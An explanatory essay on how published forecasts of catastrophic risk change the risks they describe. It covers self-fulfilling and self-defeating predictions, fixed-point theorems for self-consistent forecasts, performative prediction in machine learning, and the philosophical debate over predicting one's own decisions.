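# How arguments about catastrophic risk change the risk they describe

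## How can an argument about a risk change the risk?

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would kill or ruin a very large number of people, such as a nuclear war or the impact of a large asteroid. Scientists, officials and campaigners publish arguments about how likely such events are, and their readers' decisions can make the events more or less likely. A forecast that was sound when it was published may therefore be wrong a year later because people believed it. Writers on logic noticed the problem in the nineteenth century. Sociologists, economists and philosophers of science have since studied it under several names, including the self-fulfilling prophecy and the reflexive prediction.

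An argument about a danger can change how people understand it, which can change what they do and therefore the outcome. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Michael Nielsen (2023) writes that human action depends on human understanding, so "any change to that understanding may change our actions, and thus our outcomes." Nielsen describes argument, action and outcome as entangled, and says this accounts for much of the difficulty of reasoning about threats of human extinction. The essay is about artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but Nielsen notes that this part of the reasoning is much less specific to that subject.

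According to Nielsen, a sufficiently strong argument that something threatens extinction will probably lead people to avert the threat, so, paradoxically, the stronger the argument, the less likely the disaster. If someone had published a convincing argument around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build and use them. Nielsen's other example is climate change. As people came to understand it better, they changed what they did. In recent years, renewable energy use has typically grown by about 15% a year, and fossil fuel use by a few percent at most. Nielsen attributes only part of that difference to fears about the climate.

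The atmosphere example is imaginary, and it is an easy case because a handful of governments controlled the weapons programmes and only had to stop. Nuclear explosions have since left the atmosphere intact, so the convincing argument would have been false. It would still have stopped the bombs, and nobody would have discovered the mistake. People act on an argument because it convinces them, and false arguments sometimes convince. The climate example is real, but Nielsen's figures are evidence only that people have changed course, not that they have averted the danger. Fossil fuel use was still growing in those figures, and 15% growth from a small base can add less energy than 2% growth from a large one.

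Nielsen's claim is also about what is likely, since an argument can fail to reduce a risk in several ways. It may never reach the people who control the danger, or it may not convince them. Even if it does, they may have no effective action to take. Nielsen adds that some arguments increase the risk, because detailed evidence for a danger can itself be dangerous. The paradox is best read as a tendency, strongest where an effective action exists and the people able to take it would themselves suffer from the disaster.

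### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

A forecast is self-defeating if it causes people to act in ways that make it false or less likely, and self-fulfilling if their actions make it true or more likely. In the standard example of a self-defeating forecast, an agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast, and so many of them switch land to other uses that the glut never arrives and the price may even rise a little. The philosopher Roger Buck described this example in 1963, when it was already well known, and Harel (2026) also discusses it in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*.

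The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated the second kind with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank fails, although it would otherwise have survived for years. Merton's definition requires a belief that starts out false and becomes true through the behaviour it provokes. In another of his examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce it. Merton remarked that the prophet will then cite events as proof of having been right all along. He mentioned the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

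The wheat growers and the depositors are both looking after themselves, but the growers make their forecast false and the depositors make theirs come true, because their actions affect other people's choices differently. As growers leave wheat, the glut shrinks and wheat becomes more attractive to those who remain. Each withdrawal brings the bank closer to collapse, which gives the other depositors a stronger reason to take their money out. A forecast's content alone doesn't determine whether it will prevent or bring about what it predicts. A forecast of war, for example, could lead two governments to negotiate or to build more weapons.

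In his intellectual autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Karl Popper recalls discussing the influence of a prediction on the predicted event in *The Poverty of Historicism* and calling it the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek legend, an oracle's prophecy that Oedipus will kill his father sets off the events that lead to the killing. That prophecy fulfils itself, but Popper's term also covers predictions that undermine themselves. A Portuguese-language article on the term, *Popper e o “Efeito Édipo”*, gives the example of a forecast that a product will stay cheap for some time and then become more expensive. Buyers rush in at once and the price rises early, so the forecast is right about the rise but wrong about its date.

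Merton and Buck wrote about predictions that turn out true or false. Forecasts of catastrophe are usually probabilities, so they need a looser definition of a reflexive prediction. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) illustrates one with an election. Among voters who have made up their minds, Smith leads Jones by nine votes. Ten others will each decide by tossing a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins favour Jones, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9%. Then an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones. Jones now leads by nine and has a chance above 99.9%, though Smith could still win if all ten coins favoured Smith. A definition that required publication to switch the result with certainty would exclude this case and almost every forecast in the social sciences.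 Kopec therefore calls a prediction weakly reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event, whether by a little or a lot.

Buck's own definition was narrower in another way. It required that publishing a prediction affect whether it came true by giving people beliefs they acted on, and also that something about the publication or its consequences be abnormal, or at least unexpected. Adolf Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”*, judged this a sound account of how the idea applies in the social sciences. The definition suits the wheat economist, who is surprised by how the growers respond, but it suits a scientist who warns of a catastrophe much less well, because that scientist expects and hopes for a response. The requirement of surprise is therefore better dropped for catastrophic risks.

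The requirement of belief is worth keeping, as an example from Harel shows. A scholar predicts how many papers will appear in the unreviewed journals of a certain field, and the prediction would be one too high if the scholar didn't publish it in one of those journals. The extra paper makes the prediction true without anyone reacting to it. Such accidents don't help us understand warnings, which work only if people take in what they are told.

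### Warnings and forecasts

A prediction disturbs the future in this way only when someone announces it to the people it concerns. The logician John Venn made this point in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, a chapter of his nineteenth-century book *The Logic of Chance*: "it is not foreknowledge, but foretelling, that creates the difficulty". An observer who stays silent, or tells only a third party in private, may foresee exactly what people will do and even how they would react to an announcement. Once people hear the prediction, they have a motive they did not have before.

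Venn compared this observer to the prophet Jonah. Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, the people repent, and God spares them. Had Jonah foretold the repentance and the escape instead, the people might never have repented. Venn concluded that even a prophet with perfect foresight could not publicly predict such events correctly. That conclusion is too strong, because under certain conditions a published forecast can remain correct after people react to it. Venn also saw that the prophet could instead make a conditional statement that covers both outcomes.

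Jonah phrased his warning as a forecast. The two can differ greatly. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe has a probability of 30% if nothing is done and 5% if a government takes a certain action, and that the government is 90% likely to act. An expert who believes all this can honestly give the public quite different numbers.

A warning is a statement of what will happen unless people act. The expert who issues one says that the danger is 30%, and that figure is the risk if nothing is done. An all-things-considered forecast is a single probability that already counts on how people are expected to respond. To find it, the expert weights each risk by the chance of the corresponding choice:

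0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.5% + 3% = 7.5%

A conditional forecast is a set of probabilities, one for each possible action. In this example, the probability is 5% with the action and 30% without it. A conditional forecast is the numerical form of Venn's hypothetical statement.

One newspaper may thus print 30% and another 7.5% while quoting the same expert on the same day. Readers who see only the two figures will suppose that somebody has changed their mind or made a mistake. The distinction also affects whether a forecast can defeat itself. If the expert gives 30% as the overall probability and the government then acts, its action makes the figure wrong. If 30% is the risk if nothing is done, the statement remains as correct as it was before the government acted. People blur the two in ordinary speech, and Nielsen objects to the phrase "probability of doom" partly because people who use it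 talk as though the choice had already been made.

We can use the same arithmetic to calculate the size of the effect in Nielsen's chain. Suppose that before anyone published the warning, the government was only 10% likely to act. The all-things-considered risk was then 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30%, or 27.5%. The warning raises the chance of action to 90%, which lowers the risk to 7.5%. Publication reduces the risk by 20 percentage points only by making the government more likely to act, since the risk is still 30% without action and 5% with it.

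The example also shows that the paradox is limited by what people can do about the risk. Even the most convincing argument cannot bring the risk below 5%, because that much remains when the government is certain to act. If the best available action reduced the risk only from 30% to 28%, even an argument that convinced everyone would achieve almost nothing.

### Eclipses, asteroids and harvests

Merton believed that predictions influence events only in human affairs. He observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Venn had earlier made the same contrast using the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of astronomical tables whose publication does not affect the planets. Similarly, astronomers can announce an eclipse to everyone on Earth centuries ahead without changing where the Moon's shadow will fall.

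A forecast that an asteroid will strike the Earth can help to prevent the impact if it comes early enough for people to send a spacecraft and push the asteroid off course. A forecast can therefore change even a purely physical event, provided that people are able to affect that event. Popper thought for a time that the Oedipus effect marked the boundary between the social and the natural sciences. He gave up this view for a different reason, having come to see that in biology, even in molecular biology, expectations often help to bring about what is expected. Harel now argues that the effect can occur in any science, but only where someone can hold a belief and act on it.

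Whether a forecast can change its outcome depends largely on how the forecaster describes the event. Predicting an eclipse cannot change the eclipse, but it can change the number of eye injuries, because people who know the date can protect their eyes. Similarly, a hurricane forecast cannot divert the storm, but it can lead a town to evacuate before landfall. A catastrophe consists of harm to people, who can often reduce that harm even when they cannot stop the physical event. Most forecasts of catastrophe can therefore affect the outcome they describe.

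The effect is harder to study and allow for with catastrophes than with wheat harvests. Because farmers sow wheat every year, an economist whose forecast turns out wrong can measure how strongly the growers reacted and correct for it next season, while the growers learn how far to trust the economist. Catastrophes are rare, so there are few past cases from which to learn how people respond to the prospect of one. A forecaster also cannot run the same decade with and without a warning to compare the results, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

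The response may also be much larger, because more is at stake. In the example above, the government's action cuts the risk by 25 percentage points, so if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the action is worth up to $250 billion in expected losses avoided. A wheat forecast shifts some land from one crop to another, but if people believe a forecast of catastrophe, it can justify rebuilding a country's energy supply or abandoning a weapons programme. A response on that scale can affect the risk more than everything else the forecaster took into account. People who respond to a warning of catastrophe also usually want to prevent the predicted event, whereas the wheat growers wanted a better price and made the forecast fail as a side effect.

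Large stakes do not guarantee a large response, though. A grower who abandons wheat keeps the whole benefit of the decision, but a country that pays to reduce a global danger shares the benefit with every other country, including those that pay nothing. Humanity as a whole can therefore have an overwhelming reason to act while each of those who would have to act has only a weak one. For this reason, Nielsen's paradox should hold better for a burning atmosphere, which a few governments could have prevented by giving up one project, than for climate change, which requires action from nearly every government, company and household in the world.

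## Can a forecast be correct once people react to it?

A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can allow for the reaction before publishing, and may find a figure that is still correct afterwards. Venn thought that nobody could publicly and correctly predict what people would do once they had heard the prediction. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern took much the same view of economic forecasts. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued that any forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that altered the outcome, and that this made correct forecasting impossible. He was right that such forecasts alter the outcome, but it doesn't follow that none can be correct.

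Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in an article of the same year, worked out when there must exist a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied the price of a commodity, which depends partly on what suppliers expect it to be. Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Their reasoning applies equally well to the probability of a catastrophe.

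The response function f gives the actual probability of an event, f(p), after a forecaster announces probability p. The function is flat for an eclipse, because the forecast has no effect on whether it happens, but it is not flat for most catastrophes. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p, meaning that the announced probability is still correct after people have reacted to it.

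### The argument from the diagonal

The response function can be plotted as a curve that runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge. The horizontal axis shows the probability a forecaster announces, and the vertical axis shows the actual probability that results, both from 0% to 100%. Announced and actual probabilities are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so a forecast is self-consistent wherever the curve meets this diagonal.

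At the left edge, the forecaster has announced 0%. The actual probability cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge, the forecaster has announced 100%, so the curve must end on or below the diagonal. An unbroken curve cannot get from above a line to below it without touching the line, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate with a challenge to join the two edges of the square without lifting the pencil, leaving the square or touching the diagonal. This is the intermediate value theorem from calculus. Forecasts of several quantities at once require its counterpart in higher dimensions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

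At least one public forecast will be correct after people react to it if two conditions hold. The predicted quantity must have a lowest and a highest possible value, as every probability does. The response function must also be continuous, which means that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the actual probability jump.

However, the theorem doesn't identify the correct figure, and there may be more than one. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), the economist J. S. Jordan studied a fuller model of the economy, with markets under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

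### Three response functions

Suppose again that a catastrophe has a probability of 30% if nothing is done and 5% if the government acts, but that the chance of action now depends on the forecast. In the simplest version, the chance of action equals the announced probability. A forecast of 30% then makes the government 30% likely to act, and the response function is

f(p) = 0.05p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.30 − 0.25p

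Setting f(p) equal to p gives 1.25p = 0.30, so the self-consistent forecast is 24%. If the forecaster announces 24%, the government is 24% likely to act, and the actual risk is 24%.

A forecaster could also find the correct forecast without algebra, by repeated correction. Announcing 30% lowers the risk to 22.5%. Announcing 22.5% makes the government less likely to act, so the risk rises to 24.4%, and announcing 24.4% lowers it to 23.9%. Each correction overshoots, but the error is a quarter of the previous one.

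A mistaken forecast can leave the world safer than the correct one. The mistaken announcement of 30% led to a risk of 22.5%, which is lower than the 24% risk with the correct forecast.

Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how much the public will trust the forecast, and that each degree of trust has its own correct forecast. If the government in the example gave the forecast only half as much weight, the function would be 0.30 − 0.125p and the correct forecast would be 26.7%. A forecaster who overestimated the government's trust and announced 24% would then be wrong, because the actual risk would be 27%.

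In the next case, the authorities act only if the forecast exceeds 10%. A forecast of 10% or less leaves the risk at 30%, while any higher forecast lowers it to 5%, so every possible forecast is wrong. In the square that plots risk against forecast, the curve stays at 30% until the forecast passes 10%, then drops to 5%, so it never meets the diagonal, where forecast and risk are equal. Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the risk it produces doesn't help, because the forecasts alternate between 30% and 5% forever.

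A forecast can still be correct when the authorities act only on risks above some threshold. Suppose the risk is 30% without action and 5% with it. If the threshold were 40%, the forecaster could announce 30%, nobody would act, and the forecast would be right. If the threshold were 3%, an announcement of 5% would prompt action and also be right. But if the threshold lies between 5% and 30%, no announcement can be correct. That is a sensible place for a threshold, since a government will often find a 30% danger worth acting on and a 5% danger tolerable.

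The third case comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper's AI system announces the probability of a run on a certain bank, and readers take the announcement into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three forecasts are self-consistent. Near each of these fixed points, the next error is roughly the current error multiplied by the slope of f. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so small errors shrink and both forecasts are stable. At 60% the slope is about 1.23, so small errors grow. A forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps correcting will announce 47.6%, 44.6% and 41.0% on the way down to 10%, while one who starts at 70% will announce 71.8%,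 73.8% and 75.9% on the way up to 90%.

The newspaper therefore cannot choose a forecast on accuracy alone. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be perfectly correct, but the choice between them largely decides whether the bank survives, so whoever pays the forecaster has a reason to care which of the two the payment favours.

Palacio-Vera attributes the difference between such cases to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. When hermits predominate, a higher forecast tends to lower the outcome, so the response curve slopes downwards and can cross the rising diagonal only once. Trackers make the curve slope upwards, so it may cross several times. Warnings that prompt prevention usually produce a downward slope, while a forecast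 of war that sets off an arms race produces an upward one.

### A correct forecast that hides the danger

Real authorities rarely switch from idleness to action at exactly 10%. Suppose instead that they never act on a forecast of 9% or less, always act on one of 11% or more, and in between become steadily more likely to act. The response function is now continuous, though very steep, so a correct forecast exists. With a risk of 30% if nothing is done, the function between 9% and 11% is

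f(p) = 0.30 − 12.5(p − 0.09)

and the self-consistent forecast is 10.6%. The same calculation for greater dangers gives almost the same answer:

| Risk if nothing is done | Risk with action | Self-consistent forecast | Chance that the authorities act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 10.6% | 78% |
| 60% | 5% | 10.8% | 89% |
| 90% | 5% | 10.9% | 93% |

The danger triples from the top row to the bottom, but the correct forecast rises by only about a third of a percentage point, because it depends almost entirely on the authorities' threshold for acting. If the forecast were much above 10%, they would be sure to act and the risk would be lower than announced, while if it were much below, they would do nothing and the risk would be higher. A correct forecast therefore has to be near the threshold, where the authorities might or might not act, whatever the danger they face. Someone who read 10.6%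 one year and 10.8% the next could not tell that the underlying danger had doubled, because the authorities had also become more likely to act, and the forecast does not report that likelihood. A conditional forecast would report the risk with action and the risk without it separately.

The steepness also makes the correct forecast almost impossible to use. In the 30% case, if a forecaster rounds 10.56% to 10.6%, the actual risk becomes 10.0%. A forecast of 11% leads to a risk of 5%, and a forecast of 10% leads to a risk of 17.5%, so no forecast in whole percentages is roughly right. Repeatedly correcting the forecast also fails, because each error is 12.5 times the last until the forecasts swing between 5% and 30%, as they did with the sharp threshold.

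### How often do the conditions hold?

Harel accepts the theorem's logic but disputes its assumptions. He sorts self-defeating reactions by whether anyone could have foreseen them and whether people were trying to make the forecast wrong.

Harel calls a reaction weak if it is foreseeable and nobody is trying to falsify the forecast. He argues that even weak reactions are often discontinuous. In a mayoral election with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values, so it cannot vary smoothly with the forecast. Newspapers print polls in round numbers, and voters ignore decimals anyway. Retailers charge $39.99 because they believe demand drops suddenly at $40. Harel takes these examples from earlier critics. One of them, Richard Henshel, suspected that Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem was valid but applied to no real cases.

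The example of the ten voters is a weak objection to forecasts of catastrophe, because a vote share moves in steps but the probability that a candidate wins, or that a disaster happens, can take any value between 0 and 1. Rounding and thresholds are more serious problems, as the steep response shows. Harel also concedes that a discontinuity does not always prevent a correct forecast. Continuity guarantees one, but a curve with a jump may still cross the diagonal elsewhere, so each case has to be examined separately.

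The most ambitious reply to the problem of jumps is to randomise. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, starts from responses with thresholds, such as that of school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed level. He proves that forecasts can match outcomes on average however abruptly people respond. With authorities who act only above 10%, the forecaster would announce exactly 10% about one time in five and a shade more than 10% the rest of the time. The authorities would then stay idle one time in five, and the average risk would be

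0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

which agrees with the average forecast. The forecaster need not know the response function in advance, because a suitable algorithm can learn from past forecasts and outcomes. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes about a hundred times as many.

This answer helps someone who makes predictions about thousands of students, but it offers little to a government that hears one forecast of one catastrophe, because the forecasts are right only on average. Each forecast taken alone is still badly wrong, since the risk is 30% after a forecast of 10% and 5% after a slightly higher one.

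Perdomo doubts that matching outcomes on average is a good enough aim. In his example, the actual probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Randomising closely around 50% matches outcomes on average but leaves people as unsure as they would be about a coin toss. A forecaster who announced 0% or 100% would be wrong by one point, and the event would nearly always turn out as announced. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster here must also steer events. For a catastrophe, that advice makes sense only if somebody has first decided which way to steer, because steering towards disaster would make the outcome just as predictable as steering away from it.

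### Inventions and opponents

Harel calls a reaction strong when nobody could have foreseen it, although nobody is trying to make the forecast wrong. In his example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid is on course to hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. In response, an engineer invents one that can, and the asteroid misses. Harel argues that the physicist could not have included this reaction in the response function, because no information available beforehand pointed to the invention. The curve in the square is therefore undefined, so it makes no sense to ask where it crosses the diagonal. He quotes the economist Bruno Frey, who holds that innovative reactions are unpredictable by definition, because if people could have predicted them, they would already have used them.

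Popper had made a more general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because predicting a discovery in full would mean making it now. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. Popper was arguing against historicism, which he defined, as Z. A. Jordan notes in *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), as the approach that takes historical prediction to be the main aim of the social sciences. Harel's engineer is a small example of the same problem, except that here the prediction prompts the discovery that makes it wrong.

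Popper himself pointed out that his argument allows predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. The physicist can still warn that the asteroid will hit unless someone deflects it, but cannot describe the deflector in advance.

A forecaster can estimate the chance that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a forecaster who is unsure about some influence on the outcome can average over the possibilities, and the average is also a response function. Suppose the physicist thinks that a forecast of certain impact would give engineers a 20% chance of finding a way to deflect the asteroid, and that a lower forecast would reduce that chance proportionally. Then f(p) = 1 − 0.2p, and the self-consistent forecast is about 83%. The same averaging smooths out a threshold if the forecaster doesn't know exactly where it lies.

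This answers the claim that the response function is undefined, but it changes what "correct" means. The forecast of 83% is consistent with the physicist's beliefs about engineers, but if those beliefs are poor, it can still be far from the truth. For familiar problems, the physicist might look at how often urgent research programmes have succeeded, but an unprecedented danger may have no comparable programmes, in which case the 20% is a guess.

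Harel concedes that people also invent things when nobody has forecast anything, so creativity makes all prediction difficult, not only forecasts that people react to. He also concedes that most of what people do, such as driving to work or buying groceries, isn't creative. His narrower claim is that a forecast can provoke inventions that would otherwise have been very unlikely. This is plausible, and it matters more for forecasts of catastrophes than for forecasts of everyday behavior, because few things motivate people to invent as strongly as the prospect of a disaster.

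Harel's last category is the vicious reaction, in which people set out to make the forecast wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani had compared this case to a game of matching coins in which one player must show a coin before the other chooses. They agreed that a correct public forecast is then impossible, but dismissed the case as of no practical importance. Harel disagrees, and describes wheat growers who think the official price is too low. A ministry economist forecasts demand and supply at that price. The growers produce less than the economist predicted and accept a loss for one season, so that the shortage discredits the economist and persuades the minister to raise the price. Harel suggests that firms facing price caps may really do this, but admits that shortages have other explanations and that firms would hide any such scheme.

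People who act on a warning of catastrophe want to prevent the disaster, which can make them look like opponents of the forecaster, but they do not mind if the forecast is correct. When the chance that the government acts equals the announced probability, its response always lowers the risk, yet a forecast of 24% is correct. To make every forecast wrong, an opponent would have to raise the risk after a low forecast as well as lower it after a high one. Someone who wants to discredit a forecast of disaster need only help prevent the disaster, which does no harm. A forecast of safety is a greater concern, because the only way to falsify it is to cause the catastrophe.

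### Finding the correct forecast by repetition

Most organisations that use predictive models do not know the response function, so they repeatedly use a model, collect data on what happens, and fit a new model to those data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines when this retraining converges. Its title has become the machine-learning name for prediction that changes the thing predicted. In one of its examples, a bank decides that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from using it would produce the same model. This is the equivalent, for a whole model, of a self-consistent forecast.

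Their condition involves three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The second, β, limits how strongly a shift in the data can alter the slope of the model's error, which is what guides the fitting of a new model. The third, γ, measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model. Retraining converges on a single stable model if

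ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. The proof, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give in full, follows a change through one round. Replacing one model with another shifts the data by at most ε times the difference between them. Refitting to the shifted data then moves the new model by at most β/γ times the shift. If the product of the two is less than one, any two starting models end each round closer together than they began it, so all of them must approach the same point.

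For a single probability with errors measured by their squares, β and γ are equal, and the condition requires the response curve to be less steep than the diagonal everywhere. When the chance of action equals the announced probability, the slope is 0.25 in size, so the error shrinks to a quarter with each retraining. The bank-run function is too steep in the middle to meet the condition. Retraining on it still settles, but at 10% or 90% depending on where it starts. With a threshold, or the steep slope that replaced it, retraining can cycle forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that convergence may fail if any one of their assumptions fails.

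Retraining can converge on a model that has a larger error than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable model from the optimal one, which has the smallest error on the data that it brings about. Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that heads has a probability of 70% when the forecast is 50%, and that each ten points added to the forecast raise that probability by one point. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which matches the resulting probability. A forecast of 75% produces a true probability of only 72.5%, but its average squared error is slightly smaller because the higher forecast makes heads more likely and the coin therefore easier to predict. The difference in error is small here, but in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which the only stable model has the largest error of any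 model. Retraining is guaranteed to converge on it if the sensitivity is between half the permitted limit and the limit itself.

The theory also assumes that only the model changes the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes this by letting outside events cause part of the shift. If outside events always cause at least half of the shift, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity, because the model has less influence over its own data. But outside events also move the stable point between rounds, sometimes by a lot. In pandemic forecasting, for example, the stable point would move as viruses evolve and travel patterns change, even if nobody reacted to the forecasts.

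These results require many repetitions, which a catastrophe does not allow. The forecaster needs to learn the actual probability after each announcement, but can observe only whether the event happens. Distinguishing a 24% risk from a 22.5% risk with reasonable confidence would take about 3,000 independent trials.

The forecaster can observe people's preparations without waiting for the disaster, which helps somewhat. A published warning may lead a government to fund a defence, and the next forecast can take that funding into account. But this is not retraining in the theorem's sense, because the basic theory assumes that the world reacts to each model as if it were the first, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) stress in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. In practice, a government keeps the defence it has built when the forecast risk falls, and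 the public reacts differently to a fifth warning than it did to the first.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an alternative that does not require repetition in the real world. A forecaster who knows the response well enough to simulate it can do all the retraining inside the simulation before publishing anything. The forecaster who solved f(p) = p for the 24% forecast did this by hand. This is the only version of the method available for a catastrophe, and it has to begin with an estimate of how people will respond. According to the survey, estimating the response from data adds its own error. If the response changes gradually with the forecast, that error may do little harm, as when a forecaster who misjudged the government's trust announced 24% and the risk was 27%. If the response changes sharply, an error of half a percentage point about where the authorities' threshold lies can determine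 whether they act.

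## What does a probability of catastrophe mean when the outcome depends on our choices?

People who worry about artificial superintelligence often ask each other for a "probability of doom", a single figure for the chance that it destroys humanity. Nielsen takes the danger seriously but declines to answer, and calls the concept "badly misleading". Some choices would make disaster almost inevitable within decades and others would make it extremely unlikely, so Nielsen would rather work out which choices lead to which outcome. Nielsen came to dislike the phrase after routinely hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, ignoring their own power to change the outcome. Nielsen thinks it is useful mainly as marketing, since a very high or low figure from a respected person may make others stop and think.

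*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes a breakfast scene that helps to explain what is odd about the fatalistic answer. The owner of a guesthouse asks a guest whether she will have toast and whether she expects to order it. While the guest is still making up her mind, the second question only repeats the first. If she replies that there is a 70% chance, the owner still doesn't know whether to make any. An executive whose own decisions will largely determine whether a disaster happens gives the same sort of reply by putting the chance at 20%.

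But most people who ask about a catastrophe do not control it. They can treat a government's decision as one more uncertain fact and give it a probability, as election forecasters do with voters' decisions. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests that full information about free agents may not always reveal what they will do, even when they don't decide at random. That would rule out certainty, but a forecaster can think a government is 90% likely to act without being certain.

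Some outsiders need the overall figure. Suppose the catastrophe in the earlier example is a flood, with a risk of 30% without action, 5% with it and 7.5% overall. An insurer that has promised to pay $1 billion if the flood happens has an expected payout of $75 million. If it based its premium on the 30% figure, it would charge four times the expected payout, and if it used the 5% figure, it would collect $25 million too little. A charity that stores food for survivors also needs the overall figure, because the food is useful only if the flood happens. A charity that lobbies the government instead needs the two conditional figures and an estimate of how much its lobbying will raise the chance of action. According to the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, some philanthropists choose what to work on by how likely they think each risk is.

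The question is harder for the decision makers themselves. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people can assign a probability to their own choice while they are still making it.

### Can a decision maker predict the decision?

The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that people who are choosing do not give any of their options a probability of 0% or 100%. The strong thesis, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, is that they do not give their options any probabilities at all. Both philosophers allow onlookers to have such probabilities, and Levi also allows people to predict their own later choices.

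Spohn's first argument, from 1977, relies on a common way of measuring belief. If someone thinks 70 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, their probability of rain is 70%. This method fails for one's own actions. In an example with figures from Rabinowicz, a diner values white wine $4 more than red, and a friend offers a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if the diner orders red. The $5 profit outweighs the $4, so the diner takes the bet and orders red. If the bet instead costs $4 and pays $6, the odds are the same but the profit is only $2, so the diner refuses it and orders white. The diner's willingness to bet depends on the profit, not the odds, so no betting rate can serve as the diner's probability of ordering red.

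Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, also begins with a bet, but he argues that the betting rate exists and is absurdly high:

1. Someone prefers option A to option B, and receives an offer of a bet that pays a prize if they choose A.
2. They can now choose A or B, with or without the bet. Because they control whether the bet wins, choosing A and taking the bet is best at any price below the prize.
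3. Their fair price is therefore the whole prize. If probabilities are betting rates, they must be certain of choosing A.
4. By the weak thesis, an option that they are certain not to choose is not available to them, so B is no longer an option.
5. Only the best option is left. The principles of rational choice exist to separate good options from bad ones, and now they have nothing to rule out.

Levi takes for granted that these principles must sometimes rule something out, so he gives up the assumption that the person has probabilities for A and B.

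Rabinowicz objects to the third step. People may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if they might not change lanes. Similarly, someone who might not choose A should not pay as much as the prize for a bet on A. Levi replies that his case leaves no room for such doubts, because the person chooses the bet and the action as a package. He adds that someone who lacks control over A is not deliberating about it.

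Levi seems right about the package. But his argument and Spohn's first one both rely on the weak premise that probabilities are betting rates. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by it, since he would lie awake worrying about the money. A bet can change the chance of the event it concerns, much as a published forecast can. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) conclude in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* that a degree of belief therefore cannot be interpreted as a betting rate.

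Hájek also attacks the later steps. People who are certain that they will choose the best option may still need to deliberate to find out which option that is. Certainty also doesn't remove the other options in the ordinary sense, since a diner who is sure of ordering red wine is still able to order white.

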